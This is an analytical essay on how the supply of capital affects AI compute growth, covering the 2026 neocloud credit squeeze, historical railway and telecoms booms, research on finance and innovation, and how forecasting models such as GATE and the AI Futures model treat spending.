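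Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres (quoted in Feeley 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). SpaceX has such revenue from rockets and satellite internet. CoreWeave doesn't, but it still expected to borrow at 7–7.5% if it pledged its Nvidia chips as security, with the loan covering more than 90% of the cost of the equipment and related spending. If it raised the last tenth at 17.5%, its average rate would be about 8.3%.

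The high yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds therefore overstates what its next chips will cost to finance. The yield is probably high partly because of the secured loans, since the more chips CoreWeave pledges to secured lenders, the less is left for unsecured ones if it fails. The company planned to avoid more unsecured borrowing through 2027, so it will have to find the last tenth of the money from its own cash or by selling shares that have lost half their value.

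The heads of two of the industry's largest suppliers thought money was already limiting growth. Broadcom's chief executive called capital the biggest constraint on growth at a conference on 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *‘Brutal session’ for chip stocks shows AI trade is turning*. Later that month, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said neoclouds wanted far more capital than they could get, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure*. Both men sell chips to companies that need loans, so they have an interest in encouraging lenders. But they also see orders that customers want to place and can't pay for, information that few outsiders have.

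### What happened to construction, chip orders and labs' plans

It is too early to tell how much compute the selloff will cost. A failed share or bond sale can end a project, delay it or simply leave someone else to pay for it. So far, all the clear cases are delays or changes of funding:

| Project or company | Outcome by early December | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firmus's new data centres | Listing withdrawn, effect on building unknown | Valuation and heavy debt |
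| QTS | Existing bank loan stays in place | Investors' limits and the yield they wanted |
| CoreWeave's next chips | Secured loan planned instead of unsecured bonds | High yields |
| Edged Compute, Chicago | Opening delayed into 2028 | Late power transmission |
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion loan delayed | New US rules on chip exports |

Edged Compute had a construction problem first, and S&P Global Ratings then cut the rating on its bonds because the power would arrive late. In Malaysia, lenders hesitated because Bridge serves Chinese companies that the new export rules target, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. The rules could have delayed that loan even if AI shares had been at a record high.

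Broader counts have the same problem. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that at least 47 large US projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused permits in 2026. That total covers shortages of power, permits and money, and much of the disruption came before October. Dagens PS' *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reported that local opposition alone blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

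The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 51 gigawatts of new data centres outside China in 2027, about double the 2026 figure, and three quarters of that was already under construction, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. Even if no other projects were started, those under way would still add about 38 gigawatts, well above the 2026 total. Delays could reduce that figure, since Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the US capacity planned for 2027, and about half of that planned for 2028, to open on time.

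Chip orders seem to have held up. Nvidia's finance chief said on 1 December that the company's growth plans were intact, though she would be unlikely to volunteer bad news between formal results. In October, Amazon had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in warehouses, waiting for power and other equipment. A modest cut in Amazon's chip budget would not have slowed the growth of its computing capacity until it had installed those chips.

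The leading labs also kept their access to money and capacity. Anthropic's record listing went ahead in November, and in December an unnamed frontier AI developer signed a $7.2 billion lease with the data-centre company Hut 8. The greater danger to the labs is that a weaker supplier runs out of money. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British neocloud that still had to finance a data centre in West Virginia. If Nscale fails to raise the money or misses its deadline, Anthropic may be able to cancel. It would owe nothing for the missing capacity but would have to find compute elsewhere.

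If compute grows more slowly in 2028, economists will struggle to tell how much of the slowdown investors caused. UBS estimates that political pauses on construction threaten around 30% of the US capacity expected that year. Elections and export rules reduced the supply of capital in late 2026, and they also made it harder to build regardless of who was paying.

### Why losing money works differently from gaining it

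When investors leave, the chips they have already paid for keep running. To see how much this matters, suppose that chips last exactly five years, that the compute sold each year had been growing 2.5-fold, and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. The table shows how much compute is in operation compared with the day spending changes:

| Yearly spending on chips | After one year | After three years |
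|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing on trend | 2.5 times | 15.6 times |
| Stays flat | 1.9 times | 5.1 times |
| Halves and stays there | 1.4 times | 3.0 times |
| Stops completely | 0.98 times | 0.85 times |

If investors halved their spending, the stock of compute would still grow, but by about 44% a year instead of 150%. If they stopped spending entirely, the stock would shrink little for three years, because after such fast growth most working chips are new. It would then fall quickly, to 61% of its original size after four years and zero after five. In practice, chips would not all fail on the same day, but the decline would still be delayed. Forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues suggest that AI milestones could come several years later if compute kept growing more slowly.

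The table holds chip prices fixed when demand drops, so it probably overstates the early loss. Chip factories cost much more to build than to run, so suppliers can keep producing at much lower prices. At its recent profit margins, Micron could cut its prices by more than four fifths and still cover the direct cost of making its memory. With a one-year supply elasticity of 0.25, halving the money spent on compute would lower its price by 43% and reduce the amount sold by only 13%, so most of the drop in spending would come out of suppliers' profits.

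Over time, suppliers would cancel new factories, and the loss of compute would grow. That loss might still be smaller than the gain from an equal increase in spending, since factories that had already opened would remain after their customers left. If the memory factories due in 2027 and 2028 opened during a slump, the remaining buyers would pay much less for memory.

The weakest owners fail first, and their equipment usually passes to someone else. The research firm Gartner predicts that 80% of neoclouds will close or be absorbed by 2030. Feeley expects investment-grade companies to buy the failed companies' sites at a discount, mainly for their power connections. He thinks the chips will be worth much less, because rents for Nvidia's H100 fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. But chip rents rose again in 2026, so lenders who seized chips that year could probably have rented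 them out.

A lab with plenty of cash could gain compute from a downturn. This works better with finished data centres than with half-built ones. Half-built data centres need new money before they can run anything, and a bankruptcy court may take months to decide who owns them.

If investors pulled back, research would slow soonest at a lab that still depends on them. If nobody would fund OpenAI, it would have to cut its costs by roughly half once its reserves ran out. It would be more likely to cut experiments than the service its customers pay for.

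### What survived the railway and telecoms booms

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s shows how long construction can continue after share prices fall. Parliament had to authorise each line, and in 1845 and 1846 it approved more than 7,000 miles of railway, about three times the length of the existing network. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost around two thirds of their value by 1850. Yet investment kept rising until 1847, when it reached almost 7% of national income, according to estimates by the economic historian Brian Mitchell.

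The reason was that investors had paid a small deposit for each share and owed the rest in instalments, which the railway company could demand as building progressed. Many were still paying long after they regretted buying. The contracts behind today's data centres are much alike in this respect. Meta, for example, plans to spend about $825 billion on leases and other contracts over the coming years, and more than $450 billion of that can't be cancelled.

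The railway network grew from roughly 2,400 miles at the end of 1845 to about 6,000 in 1850, although companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved. Stronger companies took over weaker ones, and the trains kept running. But new investment fell steeply after 1847, and the next great railway boom didn't come until the 1860s.

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many of the companies' investors believed it was doubling every few months. Most of the new fibre carried no traffic at first. The Nasdaq Composite lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't return to its peak until 2015. Telecoms companies' capital spending roughly halved between 2000 and 2003, and in dollar terms it was still below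 the 2000 level two decades later, according to the trade group USTelecom.

Internet use kept growing anyway, because the cables were already in the ground and new owners could sell capacity cheaply. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company then bought a majority of it for $250 million.

AI differs from both booms in how long the assets last. Railways and fibre were useful for decades, so later users could benefit even if the first investors lost everything. After a ten-year slump, a data centre's building and power connection would still be valuable, but its chips and other hardware, about two thirds of the cost, would be worth almost nothing. But the fibre companies ran out of customers, whereas AI companies in 2026 were still competing for scarce compute. If investors leave while customers are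 still waiting, stronger companies have a reason to take over projects immediately. If customers leave too, recovery could take as long as it did in telecoms.

Parekh puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of US output, compared with 1.1% at the peak of the internet and telecoms boom. A similar percentage fall in investment would therefore do more harm to the wider economy, which could reduce what customers can spend on AI.

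### Does the supply of finance change how much innovation happens?

Investment and innovation often fall together, but this doesn't prove that less investment causes less innovation. Investors may leave because they correctly see that good ideas are running out. Economists have tried to separate the two explanations by comparing companies that depend on outside money with companies that don't.

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied 1,347 listed American technology companies from 1990 to 2004, when research and development (R&D) spending rose sharply and then fell. They estimated how each company's R&D responded to its cash flow and to the money it raised from new shares, after allowing for its past R&D. Young companies spent much more on R&D when they had more of either kind of money. Mature companies showed no significant response. If cash flow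 and share sales mattered only as signs of good prospects, they should have predicted R&D at mature companies too.

The researchers calculated that changes in young companies' finances alone could explain about three quarters of the R&D boom and its later decline. The study can't fully separate the effect of finances from that of business prospects, which may have changed more for young companies than for mature ones during the internet boom. But the result fits the bond market of 2026, where the selloff hardly affected the largest companies but forced younger borrowers to change their plans.

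Applied to AI, the study suggests that a moderate loss of outside money would have a limited effect on total compute. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta account for most of the industry's capital expenditure, and they behave like the mature companies in the study. However, they have become more dependent on outside finance since Amazon's and Meta's free cash flow turned negative. Chips are also better collateral than research, so a neocloud can still borrow in conditions where a young research company could raise no money.

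In *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, Kortum and Lerner (2000) estimated how venture capital affects patenting, using a change in its supply that had little to do with new technology. In 1979, the US government clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital, and much more money flowed into start-ups. Using data on 20 manufacturing industries, they estimated that a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate R&D. Patents are an imperfect measure, partly because start-ups may patent more to impress investors. But patents from venture-backed companies were cited more often, which suggests that these companies weren't simply patenting weaker ideas.

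More money also changes which ideas receive funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, followed American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded during investment booms were less likely to go public, but the ones that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. So investors in a boom were taking bigger risks on more original companies, not just funding worse ones.

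To test whether the money itself caused this, the researchers used the amount buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with the quality of new start-ups, but the same pension funds and endowments often invest in both. The results pointed in the same direction, although a strong economy could still have helped both buyout funds and start-ups.

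A withdrawal of capital may therefore harm unusual approaches to AI more than total spending suggests. In a later theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also showed that fear of a withdrawal can be enough to cause one. A start-up that needs several rounds of funding is a bad investment if nobody will pay for the next round, so investors who expect others to leave have a reason to leave first. A hyperscaler can pay for every stage of testing a new method itself, but a new lab with an unproven idea may not get the money for its first chips, even if the idea is good and there are plenty of chips for rent.

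## How forecasts of transformative AI treat spending

The number of years that extra money would save, or a loss of funding would cost, depends on how fast AI would improve anyway. Most forecasts that include money use the same test. They date transformative AI to the first year $t$ in which

$$S_t \times q_t \times A_t \geq R$$

Here $S$ is spending on the largest training run, $q$ is FLOP per dollar, $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms, and $R$ is the compute that transformative AI would need with today's algorithms. The left side is *effective compute*. If spending were $m$ times as high every year, and effective compute grew by a factor of $G$ a year, the date would come forward by

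$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln G}$$

Doubling spending therefore saves more time when progress is slow:

| What is growing | Effective compute grows each year by | Time saved by doubling spending |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (5 times a year) and algorithms (3 times) | 15 times | 3 months |
| Chip performance per dollar (1.4 times) and algorithms (3 times) | 4.2 times | 6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar only | 1.4 times | 2 years |

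The formula assumes that twice the money buys twice the compute, which is too optimistic when chips are scarce. Most forecasts up to 2024 made the same assumption.

### Forecasts from 2020 to 2024

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated $R$ mainly from the computation done by the human brain. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Spending would then reach the cap in the early 2040s and grow only as fast as the economy after that.

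Her median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). She expected chips and algorithms to improve more slowly than they have, each doubling in efficiency roughly every two and a half years. At those rates, spending ten times as much brings the date forward by about 2.6 years if spending has not yet reached the cap, and by four years if it has.

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also from Open Philanthropy, spending depends on what AI can do. Investment grows moderately until a "wake-up", when AI can do a noticeable share of valuable work, and grows faster after that. AI also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. An earlier wake-up therefore brings transformative AI sooner, both through extra compute and through the research that this compute makes possible.

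With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AI that could do all human work by 2040. Updating the settings for the faster progress in compute and algorithms since then moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Higher spending explains part of the difference, but the update changed too many settings at once to show how much. Investors also seem to have recognized AI's potential early. The largest companies' capex roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026 while AI revenue was still small by comparison, so the companies were spending largely in anticipation of work that AI could not yet do.

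Epoch AI's 2023 model returned to a fixed spending path with a cap, but treated both the path and the cap as uncertain. Spending started at $61 million for a training run in 2023 and grew 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year. The cap was between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. If spending tripled every year, it would reach the lower cap in 2028 and the higher one in 2032. Investors willing to spend a hundred times as much would therefore extend this growth by only about four years.

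Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that companies would build a trillion-dollar training cluster by about 2030. He expected rising AI revenue to justify each larger investment, and governments to get involved as AI's strategic importance became clear. He also projected AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

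His forecast for individual clusters was close to the plans for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the site would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s and that its chips and buildings would cost $22–28 billion.

| Forecast | What it assumed | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
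| Cotra (2020) | $1 billion training run in 2025, $1.4 billion in 2026 | About $0.7 billion and $2.6 billion, if costs rose 3.5-fold a year from Epoch's 2023 figure |
| Epoch AI (2023) | Training costs rise 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year | About 3.5-fold |
| Aschenbrenner (2024), all AI investment | $500 billion in 2026 | Approaching $1 trillion |
| Aschenbrenner (2024), largest cluster | Tens of billions of dollars in 2026, about 1 million H100s | $22–28 billion planned at Abilene, about 1.1 million H100s |

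Cotra's spending forecast was nearly right for 2025, but the growth she assumed after that was far too slow. Aschenbrenner's total for 2026 was too low, even though many readers thought it extravagant. His projection for 2028 is still roughly on trend, since the four largest companies' capex would reach $2.3 trillion that year if it kept growing at its 2026 rate. These spending figures don't confirm his expectation that AI could match human experts by about 2027, because he could still be wrong about what the compute will do.

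### How GATE chooses how much to spend

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), doesn't take spending as given. An imaginary planner decides how much the world should consume and how much it should invest, with the aim of maximising people's welfare over time. A year of consumption counts for 5% less with each year of delay. The model then works as a loop:

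1. The planner invests in compute, in ordinary capital such as buildings, and in research on chips and algorithms.
2. The planner divides the compute between training models and running them.
3. Larger training runs let AI do more tasks. With the default settings, AI starts with 10% of tasks. That share begins to rise at about $10^{30.6}$ effective FLOP and reaches 100% at $10^{36.5}$, a figure taken from Cotra.
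4. AI workers raise the world's output, and the planner reinvests part of it.

A planner who builds compute quickly has to pay an *adjustment cost*, which stands for the shortages and delays that fast expansion causes:

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi a H}\left[\left(1 + \frac{a\,I_q H}{Q}\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

$I_Q$ is total spending on compute, and $I_q$ is what the same hardware would cost without any rush. $Q$ is the existing stock of compute, and $H$ is the compute that a dollar buys. The exponent $\chi$ sets how steeply costs rise. The timescale $a$ sets how fast the stock can grow before they do. With the default values, $\chi = 4$ and $a = 2$ years, the costs are:

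| New compute added per year, relative to the existing stock | Cost of each dollar's worth of compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.34 |
| 50% | $3.75 |
| 100% | $10 |
| 200% | $39 |

At very high rates of building, new compute rises with only the fourth root of spending, so doubling spending yields about 19% more new compute. This implies a supply elasticity of one third, slightly above the 0.25 estimated earlier for a one-year response. Building more slowly lowers the cost because the stock has time to grow.

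Some evidence supports these defaults, but they are mostly judgements. The initial figure of $200 billion a year is based on AI companies' spending of roughly $50 billion a quarter in 2024. The two-year timescale matches a study of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, depending on the region. Epoch had no comparable measurement for the exponent. It chose 4 because economists often use 2 for ordinary capital, and the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand.

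The penalty looks too high for the growth seen so far. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which under the default settings would have made compute more than ten times as expensive. Actual chip prices rose far less. Suppliers expected much of that growth, but the equation treats expected growth the same as a sudden rush of orders.

Even with this penalty, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 60 times the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that year, and nearly as much as the whole world saves in a year.

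The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do their work. Suppose spending $25 trillion once brought full automation forward by one year, and that a year of full automation was worth $50 trillion. Even if full automation were ten years away, the benefit would be worth about $30 trillion today at a 5% discount rate, which is more than the amount spent. In GATE, the benefits also start well before full automation, and growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do just 30% of tasks.

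### Why real investors spend so much less

Companies can't collect all the benefits that the planner counts. If a lab's discovery helps its rivals or makes its customers richer, the lab receives only part of the value. GATE has an optional setting, the *R&D wedge*, that reduces the apparent return on research to account for this. Potlogea and Ho found that using it hardly changed the model's investment in 2025.

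But the wedge applies only to research on chips and algorithms. The planner still counts the full benefit of buying compute, while a real company that builds a data centre shares much of the value with its customers and may have to cut prices when competitors build too. The small effect of the wedge is therefore weak evidence that this problem is unimportant.

Uncertainty about how much AI will be able to do has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Together with the wedge, this cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still roughly $16 trillion.

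GATE also has no lenders, interest rates or competing companies. Its planner can move a quarter of world output into AI at once, whereas a real company has to persuade investors to give up other uses of their money. Under GATE's default settings, the planner also knows that AI will be able to replace people in every job without needing robots, and that no government will restrict AI or tax it heavily, while real investors can't be sure of any of this.

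Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main cause of the gap, but took the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak, because real investors may be responding to obstacles the model leaves out. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch itself calls the immediate jump in spending unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions. Other factors the model omits, such as AI's contribution to research outside computing, would make investment more attractive.

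GATE is more useful for studying how spending and technology interact. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed it for Epoch, praised it for distinguishing hardware advances, which improve only new chips, from software advances, which improve every chip already in use.

Under GATE's median settings, full automation arrives in 2034. Lower spending would delay it, but at first by less than the size of the cut suggests. If the planner put all $25 trillion into compute, cutting spending to the $410 billion that the four companies actually spent would reduce that year's new compute by only about two thirds, because most of the larger sum goes into adjustment costs. The loss would grow in later years because a smaller stock of compute would make catching up more expensive.

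Research spending also has a small effect in GATE. Doubling it makes chips and algorithms improve only about 10% faster. The research elasticities discussed earlier imply that doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 26–59%. If those estimates are closer to the truth, GATE's defaults understate the effect of extra research spending.

### How the AI Futures model treats compute and revenue

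The AI Futures model, the basis for the simulated 90% loss of compute described earlier, estimates $R$ from recent AI systems instead of from the brain. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to find how much effective compute AI would need to replace a lab's entire coding staff. It then estimates how quickly AI could take over the rest of AI research.

Spending enters the model through assumed paths for a lab's training and experimental compute. The model's creators expect limits on investment, chip production, energy and hiring to slow compute growth eventually, which slows the time-horizon trend. Automated research can speed it up again. But the model doesn't simulate investors raising their spending when AI does well, so anyone who expects a funding boom or crash has to change the compute path by hand.

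In a separate calculation, its creators extrapolated revenue to roughly the size of the world economy, as You and Bye did. If revenue grew 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion in December 2025, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. They give this extrapolation some weight but don't base the forecast on it, because revenue trends often change and nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate human-level AI.

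Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, used his own settings and got a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding. He moved his forecast to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and possible shortages of training data.

A simple calculation illustrates how slower compute growth could delay AI progress. Suppose compute and algorithms each improve fivefold a year, and AI is on course to automate coding at the end of 2030. If compute growth falls to 1.4-fold a year after 2028 and algorithms keep improving as before, the date slips by a little over a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, the date slips by between seven and eight years, to 2038.

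The AI Futures model lies between these extremes. Most progress in its simulations comes from software, which makes a short delay more likely, but researchers and AI agents still need compute for experiments. The slowdown study by Whitfill and colleagues is close to the second case.

### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov argues that spending on training can't keep multiplying for much longer unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. A frontier training system cost about $4–5 billion in 2024, and the Abilene system was due to cost five or six times as much in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered the 2028 figure just about plausible, but not the 2030 one.

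On Nesov's figures, training systems become about 3.55 times as powerful each year while budgets rise, but only 1.4 times once budgets stop growing. Systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Epoch's fivefold growth in training compute is higher than Nesov's rate because it also counts longer training runs.

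This affects the probability of transformative AI in any given year. Nobody knows how much effective compute it needs. If each further tenfold increase has a probability $p$ of being enough, then

$$\text{chance this year} \approx p \times (\log_{10} g_C + \log_{10} g_A)$$

where $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the yearly growth factors of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose $p$ is 10% and algorithms improve threefold a year. The yearly chance is about 10% while compute grows 3.55-fold. It falls to 6% if compute growth drops to 1.4-fold, or to 3% if algorithms slow down in proportion. The years before the slowdown are therefore the likeliest, even though the total chance keeps rising afterwards.

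Published forecasts also give transformative AI a higher chance per year in the near term than later. Epoch's 2023 model gave a 57% chance that it arrives by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. If it hasn't already arrived, these figures imply a chance of about 11% a year up to 2030, 5% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 1% a year after that. Lifland's forecast for automated coding gives a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, so the yearly chance falls from about 11% in the five years before mid-2032 to 3% afterwards. Spending limits are only one reason for the decline, since both forecasts also allow for the possibility that the task is much harder than expected.

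Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 that the rapid growth of the 2020s depended on one-off gains, such as raising budgets from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions and designing chips specifically for AI. He expected much slower progress if those gains didn't produce human-level AI by the early 2030s.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects noticeable slowing from 2027 for a different reason. Much recent progress came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Labs could scale this up at little extra cost while it used far less compute than the first stage of training. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of the first stage's compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 80%, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. So progress could slow even if spending kept growing at the same rate.

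By September 2026, Vladimir Nesov thought the fastest growth in model size was probably over (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*). He estimated that labs could build models with 2 trillion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026. He expected 200 trillion to become possible in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so each tenfold increase would take twice as long as the one before. Labs rarely publish the size of their models, so even the 2026 figure is a guess.

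### Could revenue, algorithms or automated research prevent it?

Revenue growth has already weakened the claim that budgets must stop growing in 2028. The two leading labs' annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $131 billion by October 2026. Growth of 4.1-fold a year would have brought it to about $97 billion.

Labs also rent most of their compute, so they don't need the full price of a training system at once. Epoch's estimate of yearly costs implies that a $140 billion system would cost about $31 billion a year to own and run. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. A $770 billion system would cost about $170 billion a year. If that was half of Anthropic's compute budget, and compute still took 58% of revenue, the company would need about $600 billion in yearly revenue. It could reach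 that by late 2030 if revenue grew by about 65% a year, much more slowly than it has grown so far.

The $770 billion system is therefore more plausible now than it seemed in 2025. Continuing the trend from 2028 to 2030 would provide about 12.6 times as much compute, an increase that would take seven and a half years through better chips alone. But the same trend requires a system costing over $4 trillion in 2032. Fast revenue growth postpones the limit on spending by only a few years, unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

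Once budgets level off, compute might also grow faster than Nesov assumed. A reader who replied to *Slowdown After 2028* estimated growth from the number of chips factories make instead of from spending. He expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take about 17 years instead of 22. Chip designers could also accept lower profits when demand weakens, but Nesov calculated that removing these profits almost entirely would save less than three years.

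Another reader expected better algorithms to soften the slowdown at first. Labs take time to learn to use a much larger system, and they could get more out of the chips they already had if they weren't constantly expanding. He thought progress would become obviously slower in 2031 or 2032 if compute growth dropped sharply by 2029. He also expected chip factories to reach capacity around 2028, in which case more money would help only if suppliers had started building well before then.

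Automated research is the strongest reason to doubt that progress must slow when spending slows. Some AI Futures simulations produce the self-sustaining acceleration described earlier, because AI quickly becomes better at choosing experiments. Lifland puts the chance of going from automated coding to AI far beyond human experts at 30% within one year and 60% within three. Potlogea and Ho say that GATE can't produce this kind of software-driven acceleration without absurdly fast economic growth of more than 1,000% a year. GATE's dates therefore depend more on investment than the AI Futures model's do.

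But automated research would have to arrive early enough to prevent the slowdown. Lifland's median for automated coding is mid-2032, about when a slowdown in compute after 2028 would clearly affect progress. A few more years of growing budgets could determine whether automated research arrives in time, because labs would have more compute for the experiments that automated researchers would need.

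## What one large new pool of money would change

Suppose a sovereign fund, a government or a group of investors put an extra $200 billion a year into AI. That is more than SpaceX and Anthropic together raised in their record share sales of 2026. A fund with $2 trillion in assets would have to move a tenth of them into AI every year to provide that much.

### If the whole industry shares the money

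The effect can be estimated from four assumptions:

1. Without the new money, the world spends $1.3 trillion a year on AI, roughly what analysts forecast for 2027.
2. The supply elasticity is 1, a reasonable value two or three years after the money arrives.
3. The research elasticity is one half, the middle of the range inferred from labs' budgets.
4. A buyer's share of spending equals its share of the compute in use.

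Total spending rises from $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion, or by 15%. The elasticity rule then gives

$$\text{compute} = \left(\frac{1.5}{1.3}\right)^{1/2} \approx 1.074 \qquad \text{pace} = 1.074^{1/2} \approx 1.036$$

A new $200 billion pool of money would raise the amount of compute by about 7% and its price by the same percentage. AI research would go about 4% faster, so a year's progress would take 352 days instead of 365.

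Other elasticities change the answer by a few days or weeks:

| Supply elasticity | Rise in compute | Days saved if research elasticity is 1/3 | If it is 1/2 | If it is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 7% | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| 3 | 11% | 13 | 19 | 25 |

The time saved adds up if the money keeps coming, but a fixed annual sum saves less as the industry grows. Over five years, $200 billion a year would save about nine weeks if other spending stayed at $1.3 trillion, and about five weeks if it grew by half each year. The fourth assumption also overstates the time saved in the first year, because much of the compute in use then was bought before the new money arrived.

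### If one lab gets all of it

Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $100 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. If a lab already spending that much on compute received the whole $200 billion, its spending would triple. Prices would rise by 7%, so its compute would grow 2.8-fold and its research would go about 1.7 times as fast. A year's progress would take it just over seven months.

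The supply elasticity makes little difference to this result, because one lab can outbid others for chips. Its compute grows 2.7- to 2.9-fold at every supply elasticity in the table. The research elasticity matters much more: the lab's pace rises 1.4-fold if it is one third and doubles if it is two thirds.

A little over half of the lab's new compute comes from extra production. The rest would have gone to other buyers, who get 7% less than before because chips cost more. Their research slows by about 3.5%.

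If the lab was already the leader, the world frontier speeds up as soon as the chips are running. If it was behind, the frontier slows slightly at first, since the leader is one of the buyers who lost compute. A lab that starts a year behind needs about 17 months at its new pace to catch up, after waiting for the compute. A reader who replied to an essay on the blog East Wind estimated that even "country budget level funding" would take one to two years to become working capacity. The lab would then overtake the leader two and a half to three and a half years after the money arrived, and the frontier wouldn't move faster until that point. Copying the leader's published methods could help the lab catch up sooner, but wouldn't be enough to put it ahead.

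Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this kind of advantage in 2025 when he explained why his company wanted money from the Gulf states. Without that money, he wrote, it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". This gives a lab a reason to take the money, but it is little evidence of how fast the field as a whole would move.

Compute doesn't guarantee a good model, either. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million available to OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, though perhaps half of Meta's chips were used to choose ads and posts. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that dysfunction and changes of leadership have kept Meta from ever producing a cutting-edge general-purpose model. It also says xAI built two gigantic data centres in record time, but doesn't count it among the leaders.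 These judgements are blunt, and both companies could still catch up. But xAI later rented one of those data centres to Anthropic, which suggests Anthropic had a more valuable use for it.

### Money that replaces other money

The example assumes that nobody else changes their plans. In practice, some of the $200 billion would replace money that other investors would have provided anyway. Those investors might put their money into other AI companies or leave AI altogether.

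How much the new money replaces other investors' money depends on where it goes. Discovery Loop, a lab founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1.2 billion in December 2026 and described the round as oversubscribed, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). Money from another investor in that round would mostly have replaced money from someone else.

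Nscale was in the opposite position in the autumn of 2026, when it still had to finance the data centre it had promised to Anthropic. The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal* (2026) reported that bond investors had effectively shut out Nscale, CoreWeave and Nebius. Money offered to Nscale then would have replaced very little other funding, so the same $200 billion adds more in a slump than in a boom.

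State auditors have tried to measure a similar effect for tax breaks. Virginia's legislative auditor used to assume that 90% or 100% of the state's data-centre industry came because of its sales-tax exemption. In November 2026 it lowered that to 50.2%, while Georgia's auditors attribute 30% of their state's industry to its exemption, according to Tech Trenches' *22 Cents on the Dollar*. If half of the new pool were additional, it would bring a year's progress forward by about a week. If 30% were additional, it would do so by four days.

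Even these shares may overstate the effect on the world total, because the auditors ask only whether a company would have built in their state, and many of the data centres that came for the tax break would otherwise have gone to another state. An investor could have a larger effect than a tax break, though, because a tax break covers only a small part of a data centre's cost, while an investor can fund the whole of a project that has no other source of money.

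### How rivals and suppliers could add to the effect

A large investment in one lab gives its rivals a reason to spend more. In Gan's model of competing labs, a company that is a year ahead of both its rivals wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. At the pace worked out above, a lab that started level would build that lead in about 17 months. Its rivals could use these odds to ask their own investors for more money.

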